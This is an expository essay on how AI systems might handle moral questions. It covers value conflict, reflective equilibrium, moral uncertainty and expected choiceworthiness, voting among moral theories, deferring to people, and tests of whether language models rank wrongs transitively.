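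Incommensurable values can still be comparable. For example, you may have good reason to put honesty first if your friend is about to spend their savings on printing their novel. That reason comes from the details of the case and does not set an exchange rate between the values for other cases.

A conflict between two beliefs about geography is evidence that at least one is false, but Queloz argues that a conflict between two values need not be evidence of a mistake. If you tell your friend a hurtful truth, the reason to be kind still applies, so you feel regret and may have a reason to apologise. A developer who removed every conflicting statement from a moral dataset could therefore remove true ones.

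One model, Kaleido, shows such conflicts. Given a situation, it generates 100 values, rights and duties, discards those it scores as irrelevant, and labels each of the rest as supporting or opposing the act. Queloz thinks this is a useful reminder of what is at stake, but it does not fill the gaps. GPT-4 wrote Kaleido's training data, so a relevance score estimates how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value, not how important the value is.

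Queloz concludes that people must play a larger part in moral decisions than in decisions about what to believe. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every relevant consideration and still find the options "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither is better, but they are not exactly equal, so tossing a coin would be a poor way to choose. The person has to ask which considerations matter most to them, and an adviser cannot decide that for them. The more often values conflict like this, the more such judgements people must make for themselves.

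### Conflict without contradiction

"In light of honesty, you ought to tell your friend" and "in light of kindness, you ought not to" describe conflicting pro tanto reasons. Both can be true, just as a house can be near a station and far from the sea. A contradiction would need two opposing verdicts about the same act, such as "all things considered, you ought to tell your friend" and "all things considered, it is not the case that you ought to".

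Queloz also discusses conflicts between two acts, as when you ought to visit each of two sick friends but cannot visit both. This produces a contradiction only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. A pluralist can reject either assumption. Moral conflict therefore gives little reason to think that moral truths are inconsistent, although they may be less coherent than truths about geography.

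Even so, they have some coherence. Supervenience links the verdicts on like cases. Reasoning from harder to easier cases, which settled most of MedEthEx's answers, links many others. A model that had lost the verdict on an equally autonomous but less harmful refusal could recover it from the antibiotic patient's case, much as we recovered the missing statement about the grid. This inference doesn't need a common unit for autonomy and health, because the less harmful refusal is no worse on either.

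Such inferences become rarer as the number of values grows. Suppose a new case is equally likely to be easier or harder on each value, independently of the others. It is then easier on all of them one time in eight with three values, and one time in 1,024 with ten. Holism of reasons would weaken the inferences further, because a feature that makes one case easier might make another harder.

A hard conflict may also be a real feature of morality that a model can represent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any ordering of plural values must weight them arbitrarily, break transitivity, or cover only some of them while being presented as complete. But a model could rank some pairs of acts and leave others unranked without being presented as complete. It could also distinguish parity from equality. A slightly higher salary would make one of two exactly equal careers the better choice,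 but it might not if the careers were on a par.

A narrower version of Queloz's argument still holds. If autonomy outweighed a moderate harm in one case and was outweighed by a severe harm in another, coherence alone does not determine what to do about a harm in between. Queloz is also right that developers should not treat every clash between values as an error in the data. Shapelessness is a separate issue, since verdicts could support one another even if they had no pattern in non-moral terms.

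The conclusion about human agency is harder to assess. Queloz accepts that people would have to decide for themselves whether to follow advice even if all moral truths fitted together, so conflict between values only adds to a role they already have. The career example also concerns the chooser's own life, whereas a carer should not settle the antibiotic patient's case by what matters most to the carer, and two patients in the same position have a claim to the same treatment.

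Muriel Leuenberger, another philosopher, prefers general AI advisers to ones that adapt to each user because these decisions are personal. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz replies that both kinds of adviser are limited because ethics is not systematic.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Moral philosophers have a method for seeking coherence, called reflective equilibrium. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces it to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference, and credits John Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics. A person starts with judgements they hold on reflection and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

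For example, a carer might begin with the principle that carers must accept every refusal, then meet a patient whose depression has distorted their view of a simple operation. If the carer is confident that they should try again to persuade the patient, the principle needs a condition that the refusal be autonomous. The carer might then reconsider an earlier decision to press a patient who had refused for well-considered reasons.

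Wide reflective equilibrium also brings in background theories, such as psychological findings about how people judge. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the judgements and principles being examined. For example, such evidence that people condemn an act mainly out of disgust could be a reason to discount their judgements about it.

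Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the model to fit the labels but never adjusts the labels. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) similarly warns against equating optimisation with reflective equilibrium, because optimisation pursues a fixed objective while reflective equilibrium revises principles and judgements. The difference is smaller if a program can revise both principles and judgements, as the next model does.

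### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn the method into a computer model. It contains a list of sentences and the logical links between them. A person accepts some of the sentences as commitments and holds a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. In the main examples, the combination receives the score

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

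Account is higher when the theory's implications match the person's commitments more closely. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. Faithfulness falls when the person drops or reverses an initial commitment, but adding new commitments does not lower it.

The program holds the commitments fixed and finds the highest-scoring theory, then holds that theory fixed and finds the highest-scoring commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

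Beisbart and colleagues don't give the sentences in their examples any content, but one of the examples fits a medical reading. Suppose someone starts with the five judgements below and considers two principles. The "choice" principle is that a competent adult's wishes about their own life always settle what to do. The "health" principle is that we must always do what is best for a person's health.

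| Starting judgement: it is right to… | Choice principle | Health principle |
|---|---|---|
| let a competent patient choose between equally good treatments | agrees | silent |
| accept a competent patient's refusal of antibiotics | agrees | disagrees |
| give a competent patient a helpful treatment they want | agrees | agrees |
| hold back a competent adult who insists on crossing an unsafe bridge | disagrees | agrees |
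| treat an unconscious patient whose wishes are unknown | silent | agrees |

The five judgements are consistent, but neither principle explains them all. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program first adopts the health principle and a separate rule about equally good treatments. It then reverses the judgement about antibiotics. Next it drops the separate rule, because one principle is simpler than two. Finally, it drops the judgement that the rule had explained.

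Adopting the choice principle would have scored just as well. The person would then have reversed the judgement about the bridge and dropped the one about the unconscious patient. The program breaks ties at random, so two people could start with the same judgements, follow the same rules and end up disagreeing about antibiotics. A pluralist could fairly object that the five original judgements were better than either result, and that the program revised them only because the formula weights systematicity so heavily.

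The program always stops, and its score never falls along the way. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and it found the best possible score in 95 per cent of runs. In about 71 per cent of all runs, it found the best score and the theory also implied all the final commitments and nothing else, which they call full reflective equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the program found the best score in 88 per cent of 500 runs and reached full equilibrium in about 57 per cent.

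These results show that people can state the method precisely and that it usually achieves its own aims, but not that it leads to the truth. The score measures only how well the commitments and theory fit together and how much of the starting point remains. Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee that people will agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

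### Moral theories as curves

Giving up a judgement for a simpler principle can be reasonable if the judgement is likely to be wrong. Beckstead (2013) compares moral theories to curves that scientists draw through noisy measurements. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, but it will usually predict worse than a simpler curve that misses a few. In ethics, people's intuitions are the data points and their biases are a source of measurement error.

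On Beckstead's Bayesian account, a theory's probability depends on how well it fits the intuitions and on its prior probability, which reflects background knowledge, hunches and standards such as simplicity. Suppose a complicated theory fits all of 20 yes/no judgements and a simple one fits 18. If each judgement independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the evidence favours the complicated theory by (0.9/0.1)², or 81 to 1. If the chance is only 60 per cent, the ratio falls to (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1. Someone who initially thought the simple theory ten times as probable should switch to the complicated one in the first case, but in the second should keep the simple theory and treat the two judgements it doesn't fit as probable errors.

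Beckstead thinks intuitions are less reliable than most philosophers hope, so he warns against rejecting a good theory because of a few counterexamples. Collecting more intuitions will not always help, since people can share a bias, including the annotators in a large panel. But following Beckstead's warning could lead someone who strongly favoured the health principle to dismiss a correct judgement about the antibiotic patient.

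It is also unclear why moral truth should be simple. Queloz quotes an essay in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argue that simplicity is a sensible guide in physics because the equations may be getting closer to describing an independent reality. Ethics, in their view, deals with a mixed set of human concerns, with nothing hidden beneath them for a simple theory to discover.

Beckstead's account can accommodate this objection because it does not require any particular prior, so a pluralist can give complicated theories a high prior probability. Simple rules may still predict better when labels are few and noisy, but that does not show that morality is simple.

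### When two principles fit equally well

Suppose a doctor learns in confidence that a patient may cause other people serious harm, and must decide whether to warn them. A model has labels for four such cases and must answer a fifth:

| People at risk | Chance of harm to each | Expected number harmed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | warn |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | keep the secret |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | warn |
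| 3 | 5% | 0.15 | keep the secret |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | ? |

One principle is to warn if the expected number of people harmed is at least 0.5. Another is to warn if any one person's chance of harm is at least 50 per cent. Both fit all four labels, and each has a single threshold. In the fifth case, however, the first principle requires a warning and the second forbids one. They would still disagree with any other thresholds that fit the four labels.

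Coherence does not favour one over the other either, because each principle fits its own answer perfectly. The four labels have the same probability under both principles, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. If these are the only two candidates, a model that began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first will give "warn" a probability of 80 per cent, and one that began with the opposite odds will give it 20 per cent.

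The choice between the two principles rests on a prior moral preference about whether small risks to many people add up or each person's claim counts separately. In a language model, that preference may come from the training text without anyone having chosen it. A million more labels for cases with one person at risk would not help make the choice, because the two principles agree on all such cases. If a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time labelled the fifth case, that could shift the odds by a factor of nine, but the model would then be relying on the judge's answer instead of working out its own.

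## Choosing an act under moral uncertainty

A doctor who thinks a warning is 80 per cent likely to be right still has to decide how to act, and that decision depends partly on what the 80 per cent measures.

### What a probability can stand for

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The figure may reflect uncertainty about the facts, such as a 60 per cent chance that the patient understands the treatment. It may instead reflect uncertainty about which moral view is right, as when the patient clearly understands but the model assigns only 60 per cent credence (degree of belief) to the view that a competent refusal is final. Or it may be the share of annotators who chose "accept", which a model could predict exactly. Factual and moral uncertainty can also combine. If accepting is right only when the patient is competent and competent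 refusals are final, a 75 per cent chance of the first and an 80 per cent credence in the second give 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Each kind of doubt requires different evidence. Talking with the patient may show whether they understand, but not whether understanding is enough. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how annotators are split.

Researchers often treat moral disagreement and moral uncertainty as the same thing. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines a theory's credence as the extent to which a society advocates it. This is a reasonable way to share influence among people who disagree, but it measures the probability that a theory is true only if the theory's popularity is good evidence for it.

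### Averaging over moral theories

Suppose the doubt really is about morality, and the carer can accept the refusal, try again to persuade the patient, or override the refusal. Each moral view gives each act a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the view favours it. The expected choiceworthiness of an act A is

EC(A) = Σ credence in T × choiceworthiness of A according to T, summed over all theories T.

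| | Accept | Persuade | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy view (credence 0.6) | 10 | 7 | −20 |
| Welfare view (credence 0.4) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6 | 7.4 | −8 |

The sum for persuasion is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend choosing the act with the highest sum. Here that act is persuasion, although neither view ranks it first. Persuasion has the highest sum as long as the credence in the autonomy view is between about 7 and 73 per cent.

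A simpler rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which here means accepting the refusal. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose the carer realises that the autonomy view has two versions, which differ only about teenage patients, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The welfare view now has the highest credence, so following the rule means overriding an adult's refusal, even though nothing relevant to that adult has changed. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem because the two versions of the autonomy view still have a combined credence of 0.6.

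Choosing the act most likely to be permissible also avoids the problem, but it ignores how serious a mistake would be. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who must choose how to use a medicine and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it does not matter at all. Each of two options is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third option seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, because it is only slightly wrong on both views.

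One objection to averaging is that a moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its truth is not a matter of chance. The same is true of the claim that the 1,000th digit of π is 7, yet someone who has not worked out the digit should be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is 7. *Moral Uncertainty* also imagines Sophie, who doubts whether chickens are persons but cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what personhood requires. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat one. This is a good reason to use the same formula for moral and factual doubt, although Sophie would still need to know the source of her doubt to look for the right evidence.

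The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that good people care about things like other people's welfare or keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a person can care about those things and about rightness. A carer who values kindness and respect directly can still be unsure which matters more in a given case, and the calculation applies to that doubt too.

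### When a tiny credence decides

Now add a third view, with a credence of only 0.001, that treats any pressure on a patient as monstrous. It scores persuasion at −100,000 and the other two acts at 0. The other credences shrink slightly to make room for it, and the expected choiceworthiness of persuasion becomes

0.999 × 7.4 − 0.001 × 100,000 ≈ −92.6.

Accepting still scores about 6 and treating the patient by force about −8, so persuasion falls from first place to last. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A view that the carer almost entirely rejects determines the choice because the numbers it assigns are so large.

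Szabo and colleagues give the example of a firefighting robot that can enter one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The utilitarian view scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because entering the left room saves two people on average. A duty-based view treats rescuing the visible person as a nearly absolute duty, and scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. With 99 per cent credence in the utilitarian view and 1 per cent in the duty-based view, expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues prove that, whatever views an agent starts with, adding views with an arbitrarily small total credence can determine how expected choiceworthiness ranks the options.

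They propose two remedies. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores for each act before averaging, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end. If the share is 10 per cent, the third view drops out of the calculation for persuasion, which wins again. The other remedy compares acts by their median scores. No group of views with less than half the credence can then dominate in this way, but a view with more than half always does. In the refusal case, the median rule ignores the welfare view and chooses acceptance.

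Trimming also has a drawback, because high stakes should sometimes outweigh a low credence. Peter Singer argues that failing to give a large part of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. By their rough estimate, someone with at least 10 per cent credence in Singer's conclusion should give the money, while someone with less than 1 per cent may keep it. A rule that trims 10 per cent from each end would discard Singer's view at a credence of 9 per cent, however many lives were at stake.

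Trimming is easier to justify when the extreme number is doubtful. In a learned model, −100,000 may be an estimation error, and a designer should check it before relying on it. Checking does not help with theories that treat some acts as infinitely wrong. If every act has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, no act has a defined expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that factual doubts, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven, raise the same problem, and they concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution.

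### Scores without a common scale

All these calculations assume that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on another. Halving the welfare view's scores from 0, 8 and 10 to 0, 4 and 5 doesn't change the preferences they express, but it lowers persuasion's total to 5.8, so acceptance has the highest total, at 6. Multiplying the original welfare scores by 25 instead gives overriding the highest total. Any of the three acts can therefore be selected by an arbitrary choice of units.

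*Moral Uncertainty* shows that two theories can agree about some cases without that agreement giving them a common unit of value. Utilitarianism counts everyone's gains in well-being equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one. But suppose a drug would give someone nine more years of life, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore corresponds to 9 utilitarian units in the first case and nearly 17 in the second.

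Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best act as equally good on every theory, and the worst act as equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide acts sharply into good and bad. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible act condemns 10 billion people to lives of agony. If Lockhart's proposal is applied across all possible choices, lying is as bad on the first theory as that catastrophe is on the second. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer who has come for her family, even though she has only 1 per cent credence in the ban.

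They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. This means subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For theories that only rank acts, they recommend a Borda vote. One version scores each act by the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. These are the results for the refusal case, using only the three available acts and the original two views:

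| Method | Accept | Persuade | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 6 | 7.4 | −8 |
| Best act 1, worst act 0 on each view | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Equal variance | −0.07 | 0.54 | −0.47 |
| Borda vote | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Persuasion wins under the first three methods because its score is close to the highest under each view. The Borda vote ignores how close the scores are, so its result is acceptance.

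Nobody can wrong a theory by giving it too little influence, so fairness, the usual reason for giving theories equal influence, does not apply. If one theory implies that more is at stake than another does, the calculation should reflect that. *Moral Uncertainty* therefore recommends equal influence only where there is no fact about how two theories' scores compare.

### Agents that vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tested voting methods on agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The utilitarian reward function counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based one counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing someone in front of the trolley as worse than diverting it.

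In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each moral theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against acts over a whole episode. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the act with the highest total. Because the learners compete, they learn to vote tactically.

This led to two failures. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the main track, since each learner spent its whole budget on its preferred act. When a second trolley problem followed with unknown stakes, the learners saved some votes for it, and the number of people began to matter. The other failure appeared when the agent had three options:

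| | Push a large man | Divert the trolley towards 2 people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is a natural compromise, but the agent almost never chose it under Nash voting. Equalising the variance of the scores removed both failures, and the agent then diverted the trolley when the credences were similar.

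Variance voting has a different fault. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one. The agent never chose this option, but adding it made the agent much more likely to let the trolley hit the larger group. This happens because variance voting divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. In a single choice with five people on the main track, the extra option raises the standard deviation from 2 to about 140 for the utilitarian scores and from 0.5 to about 4.5 for the duty-based scores. That weakens the utilitarian preference about the trolley 70-fold, but the duty-based preference only 9-fold.

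Removing an obviously terrible option would solve this example, though Ecoffet and Lehman don't know how to extend that solution to subtler cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting method that doesn't use chance must always follow one theory if it never picks an act that every theory ranks below some other act and never lets an irrelevant option change the result. Designers therefore have to decide which fault they can tolerate. They also have to supply the credences, which these agents did not learn.

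### Votes by learned models of people

When the uncertainty is disagreement among people, the voters can be models of those people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. They estimated a set of weights for each of 1.3 million respondents, using about 14 choices per person, and then averaged the weights. For a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

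They prove that, given their model of preferences, all the common voting rules would count this outcome as a winner. Under two of those rules, removing a losing option also never changes the winner, so the doomsday problem does not arise. These guarantees are possible because averaging has turned the population into a single, slightly inconsistent voter. The averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, since their estimated weights are larger.

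The system's choice matched a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The shortcut therefore rarely changes the choice, but these figures do not measure whether the individual models are accurate or whether their votes lead to the right act. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that the decisions are "credible", not that they are ethical.

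Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes one voter who would rather sacrifice pedestrians and another who would rather sacrifice passengers, although both want fewer deaths. If 60 per cent of voters are like the first and 40 per cent like the second, with equally strong preferences, the average favours passengers in every dilemma with equal numbers on each side, so the minority never gets its way in these cases. Giving each voter a budget of votes, as in Nash voting, could let a minority save them for the choices it cares about most.

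The choice of voters also matters. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that visitors to the website may be badly informed or careless. They contrast these visitors with the voters in a related project for a Pittsburgh food charity, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged who should receive donations. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. The charity's voters also have a better claim to decide, because its work affects them directly.

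### Models trained on different theories

Another approach is to train a separate model on each moral theory. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three language models, one each on utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgements. They equalised the spread of the models' scores and averaged them, giving each theory equal credence because surveys show that philosophers divide almost evenly between the three kinds. On a separate test of common-sense moral judgements, the models were right 76.5, 71.5 and 77.1 per cent of the time individually and 82.3 per cent when combined.

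This improvement provides little evidence about moral uncertainty, because three classifiers with the same accuracies and independent errors would reach about 84 per cent by simple majority vote, whatever their subject. The training data also represent the theories only loosely. For example, the people who labelled the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues asked three doctoral students in philosophy to assess the system, and all three said it would not help an expert, because it gives no reasons.

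More recent work considers plans and contexts instead of single verdicts. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories in order of priority instead of giving them credences. In its example, stealing insulin is the best plan under a utilitarian theory, but waiting is better under an absolute rule. If the absolute rule has priority, the agent waits. This ranking needs no common scale, but it lets the smallest difference between plans under a higher-ranked theory override any difference under a lower-ranked one, however large. When theories share a rank, the planner needs another way to choose, such as comparing arguments about how each plan might turn out.

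*Accounting for Context* (2026) studies how context affects the credences in ethical theories, and therefore the combined scores. A small change in credence can change which act is recommended. If the credence in the autonomy view rises from 0.6 to 0.75, acceptance scores 7.5 and persuasion 7.25, so the carer should accept the refusal. Such a change makes sense if credences describe which considerations people apply in a hospital or at home. It is harder to justify if they measure the probability that a universal moral theory is true, because a change of setting is not evidence about whether the theory is true.

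### Adding or multiplying

Expected choiceworthiness adds up weighted scores, so a large gain on one view can make up for a heavy loss on another. A contractualist approach looks for an option that everyone could agree to. One version, the Nash product, multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

Nash product = Π (benefit to each group)^(group's weight).

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which approach people prefer. They asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals, each with different benefits for three groups. Suppose one proposal gives three equal groups savings of $1, $101 and $101, and another gives each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153. The second has a much larger product, 132,651 against 10,201, because a very small share for one group greatly reduces the product.

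When the two methods disagreed, 116 of 216 responses without charts followed the product and 37 followed the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 followed the product. The version without charts is less informative because people had trouble with the numbers. Even when both methods recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it.

The methods may not disagree often in practice. Moore and colleagues found disagreements in 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine (about 0.7 per cent) and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday dilemmas (about 1.5 per cent). These counts depend heavily on how researchers turn a dilemma into numbers.

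The experiment supports using the Nash product to divide benefits among people, since a group that gets almost nothing can complain of unfair treatment. It is weaker evidence for using the product to weigh moral theories, because giving a theory little weight doesn't treat anyone unfairly in that way. The product also requires positive scores. Using it for the refusal case would mean raising the −20 for overriding above zero, and the size of that adjustment can change which act scores highest.

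### Asking first

A carer may be able to ask an ethics committee before deciding. Suppose the committee identifies the right view 80 per cent of the time, whichever view that is. It will favour the autonomy view with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Bayes' rule then raises the credence in that view to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 per cent, and accepting becomes the best act, with a score of about 8.6. If the committee favours the welfare view, the credence in the autonomy view falls to about 27 per cent, and persuasion remains best at about 7.7. The average over both answers is

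0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.73 ≈ 8.2.

Without advice, the best score was 7.4. Asking is therefore rational if the delay and trouble lower the score by less than 0.8. A committee that was right only 60 per cent of the time would not help with this decision, because persuasion would remain the best act whatever it advised.

The same test applies to questions about the facts. Asking the patient to explain the treatment in their own words takes a few minutes and may change what the carer should do. Factual questions are usually the best place to start, because people can quickly settle many factual doubts but few moral ones.

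### When a model should abstain

A model can leave the decision to a person instead of giving a verdict. While a hospital patient waits for that decision, an untreated infection may get worse. Deferring is rational when the person's decision is likely to be enough better than the model's to justify the delay.

Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that the doctor should warn the people at risk. If wrongly warning and wrongly not warning each carry a loss of 10, answering has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Referring the case to a person carries a loss of 1, plus the expected loss from that person's errors. If the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, referral has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the model should refer the case. If the person is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 2.5, and the model should answer. The calculation depends on the 80 per cent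 being accurate, because a model that is confidently wrong will answer when it should refer.

A model can also abstain on part of a question. When people cannot fully compare the values at stake, *Moral Uncertainty* suggests ranking one act above another only if it scores higher on every acceptable way of filling in the missing numbers. The same test can handle an uncertain exchange rate between theories. Suppose a point on the welfare view may be worth anything from half a point to two points on the autonomy view. Overriding loses to persuasion throughout that range, so the model can rule it out. Acceptance beats persuasion at the low end but loses at the high end, so the model should leave that choice to the carer. Precedents can also leave a case open, when no earlier decision settles it.

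This rule can make an agent abstain too often. An agent might have 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a theory on which nobody's welfare is comparable with anyone else's. If the missing numbers can take any value, some values will make curing one person's headache score higher than saving a hundred other people, so the agent could never rank the two acts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord avoid this result by equalising the variance of the theories, which limits the effect of the tiny credence. A designer could also set reasonable limits on the missing numbers, but would have to defend them.

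### Keeping a choice open

A reversible act is valuable when the carer expects to learn something while the choice can still be changed. Suppose the committee can reply tomorrow, and the carer can keep the patient comfortable until then. If waiting lowers the expected value by 0.5, the plan to wait and then follow the advice has a value of 8.2 − 0.5 = 7.7, which is better than trying to persuade the patient now. If the infection is spreading and waiting lowers the value by 1, the plan has a value of 7.2, and the carer should try to persuade the patient today. If no new information is coming, waiting only lowers the value.

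Trying to persuade keeps more options open than overriding does. The carer can still accept the refusal afterwards, and the conversation may reveal a misunderstanding or a reason nobody had recorded. The scores in the table don't include this benefit.

Whether an act is reversible can depend on the moral view. A carer who treats a patient by force can stop the next day, and on the welfare view little may be lost. On the autonomy view, stopping does not undo the wrong already done to the patient. A model that classifies acts as reversible by their physical effects alone would not account for this wrong. Accepting a refusal is reversible only while treatment would still work, so a model that assumes doing nothing is always reversible would also make mistakes.

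## Are language models' moral choices consistent?

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires numerical scores. A language model's choices can provide these scores only if the choices fit a ranking, which must be transitive: if A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C.

### Cycles and the money pump

Suppose a model judges that lying to a patient is worse than breaking a confidence, that breaking a confidence is worse than ignoring a patient's distress, and that ignoring the distress is worse than lying. Numbers that measured wrongness would have to satisfy

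u(lying) > u(breaking a confidence) > u(ignoring distress) > u(lying),

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. If the judgements are transitive and also complete, meaning that every pair of wrongs can be compared (ties are allowed), suitable numbers exist for any finite list.

Someone with these judgements could be exploited by the money pump, paying for each swap until they were back to lying. A person who foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first trade, and nobody actually sells wrongs this way. But even without the money, a moral adviser couldn't recommend the least wrong act, because the cycle doesn't have one.

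Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that "worse than" is transitive. A slightly milder pain that lasts many times longer seems worse than two years of torture, and a still milder pain that lasts much longer again seems worse than that. After enough steps, transitivity implies that a mild headache lasting for an immense time is worse than two years of torture, which many people find unbelievable. Defenders of transitivity reply that one of the steps must be mistaken, or that intuitions about immense lengths of time are unreliable.

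Pluralists who think some values are incommensurable reject completeness instead. Suppose a beating is slightly worse than a shove, and a betrayal cannot be ranked against either. If a test forces someone to choose, they might call the betrayal worse than the beating, and later call the shove worse than the betrayal. Combined with the judgement that the beating is worse than the shove, these answers form a cycle, although the person never held a cyclical view. A cycle of forced choices therefore shows that no single ranking produced them, but not that the chooser is irrational.

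### Seven wrongs, two at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity. They used one-sentence stories in which someone violates one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one group of stories, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), a man tells his girlfriend that she must convert to his religion (liberty), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team (loyalty).

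The stories came in six groups of seven, ranging from more to less severe. Each group made 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to name the morally worse situation by replying only "1" or "2". The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets across all the models. They read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, the first piece of text in its reply, instead of collecting repeated answers.

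"Rational inference from learned models of moral situations" applies three tests to each set. A set fits one ranking if the model picks the higher-ranked wrong with probability at least 0.5 in all 21 pairs. It fits decisively if that probability is always at least 0.9. The third test allows the model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice, which might suit a system meant to reflect several reasonable moral outlooks.

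A mixture of rankings can pass the third test and fail the first. Suppose a model uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy a third of the time each. It then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with a probability of two-thirds. The majorities form a cycle, although every ranking behind them is transitive. For any three wrongs, a mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1,

where P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x as worse than y. Seven wrongs bring further conditions, so the researchers had a computer check whether some weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings gives the observed probabilities.

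| Model | Sets that fit one ranking (of 12) | Decisively | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

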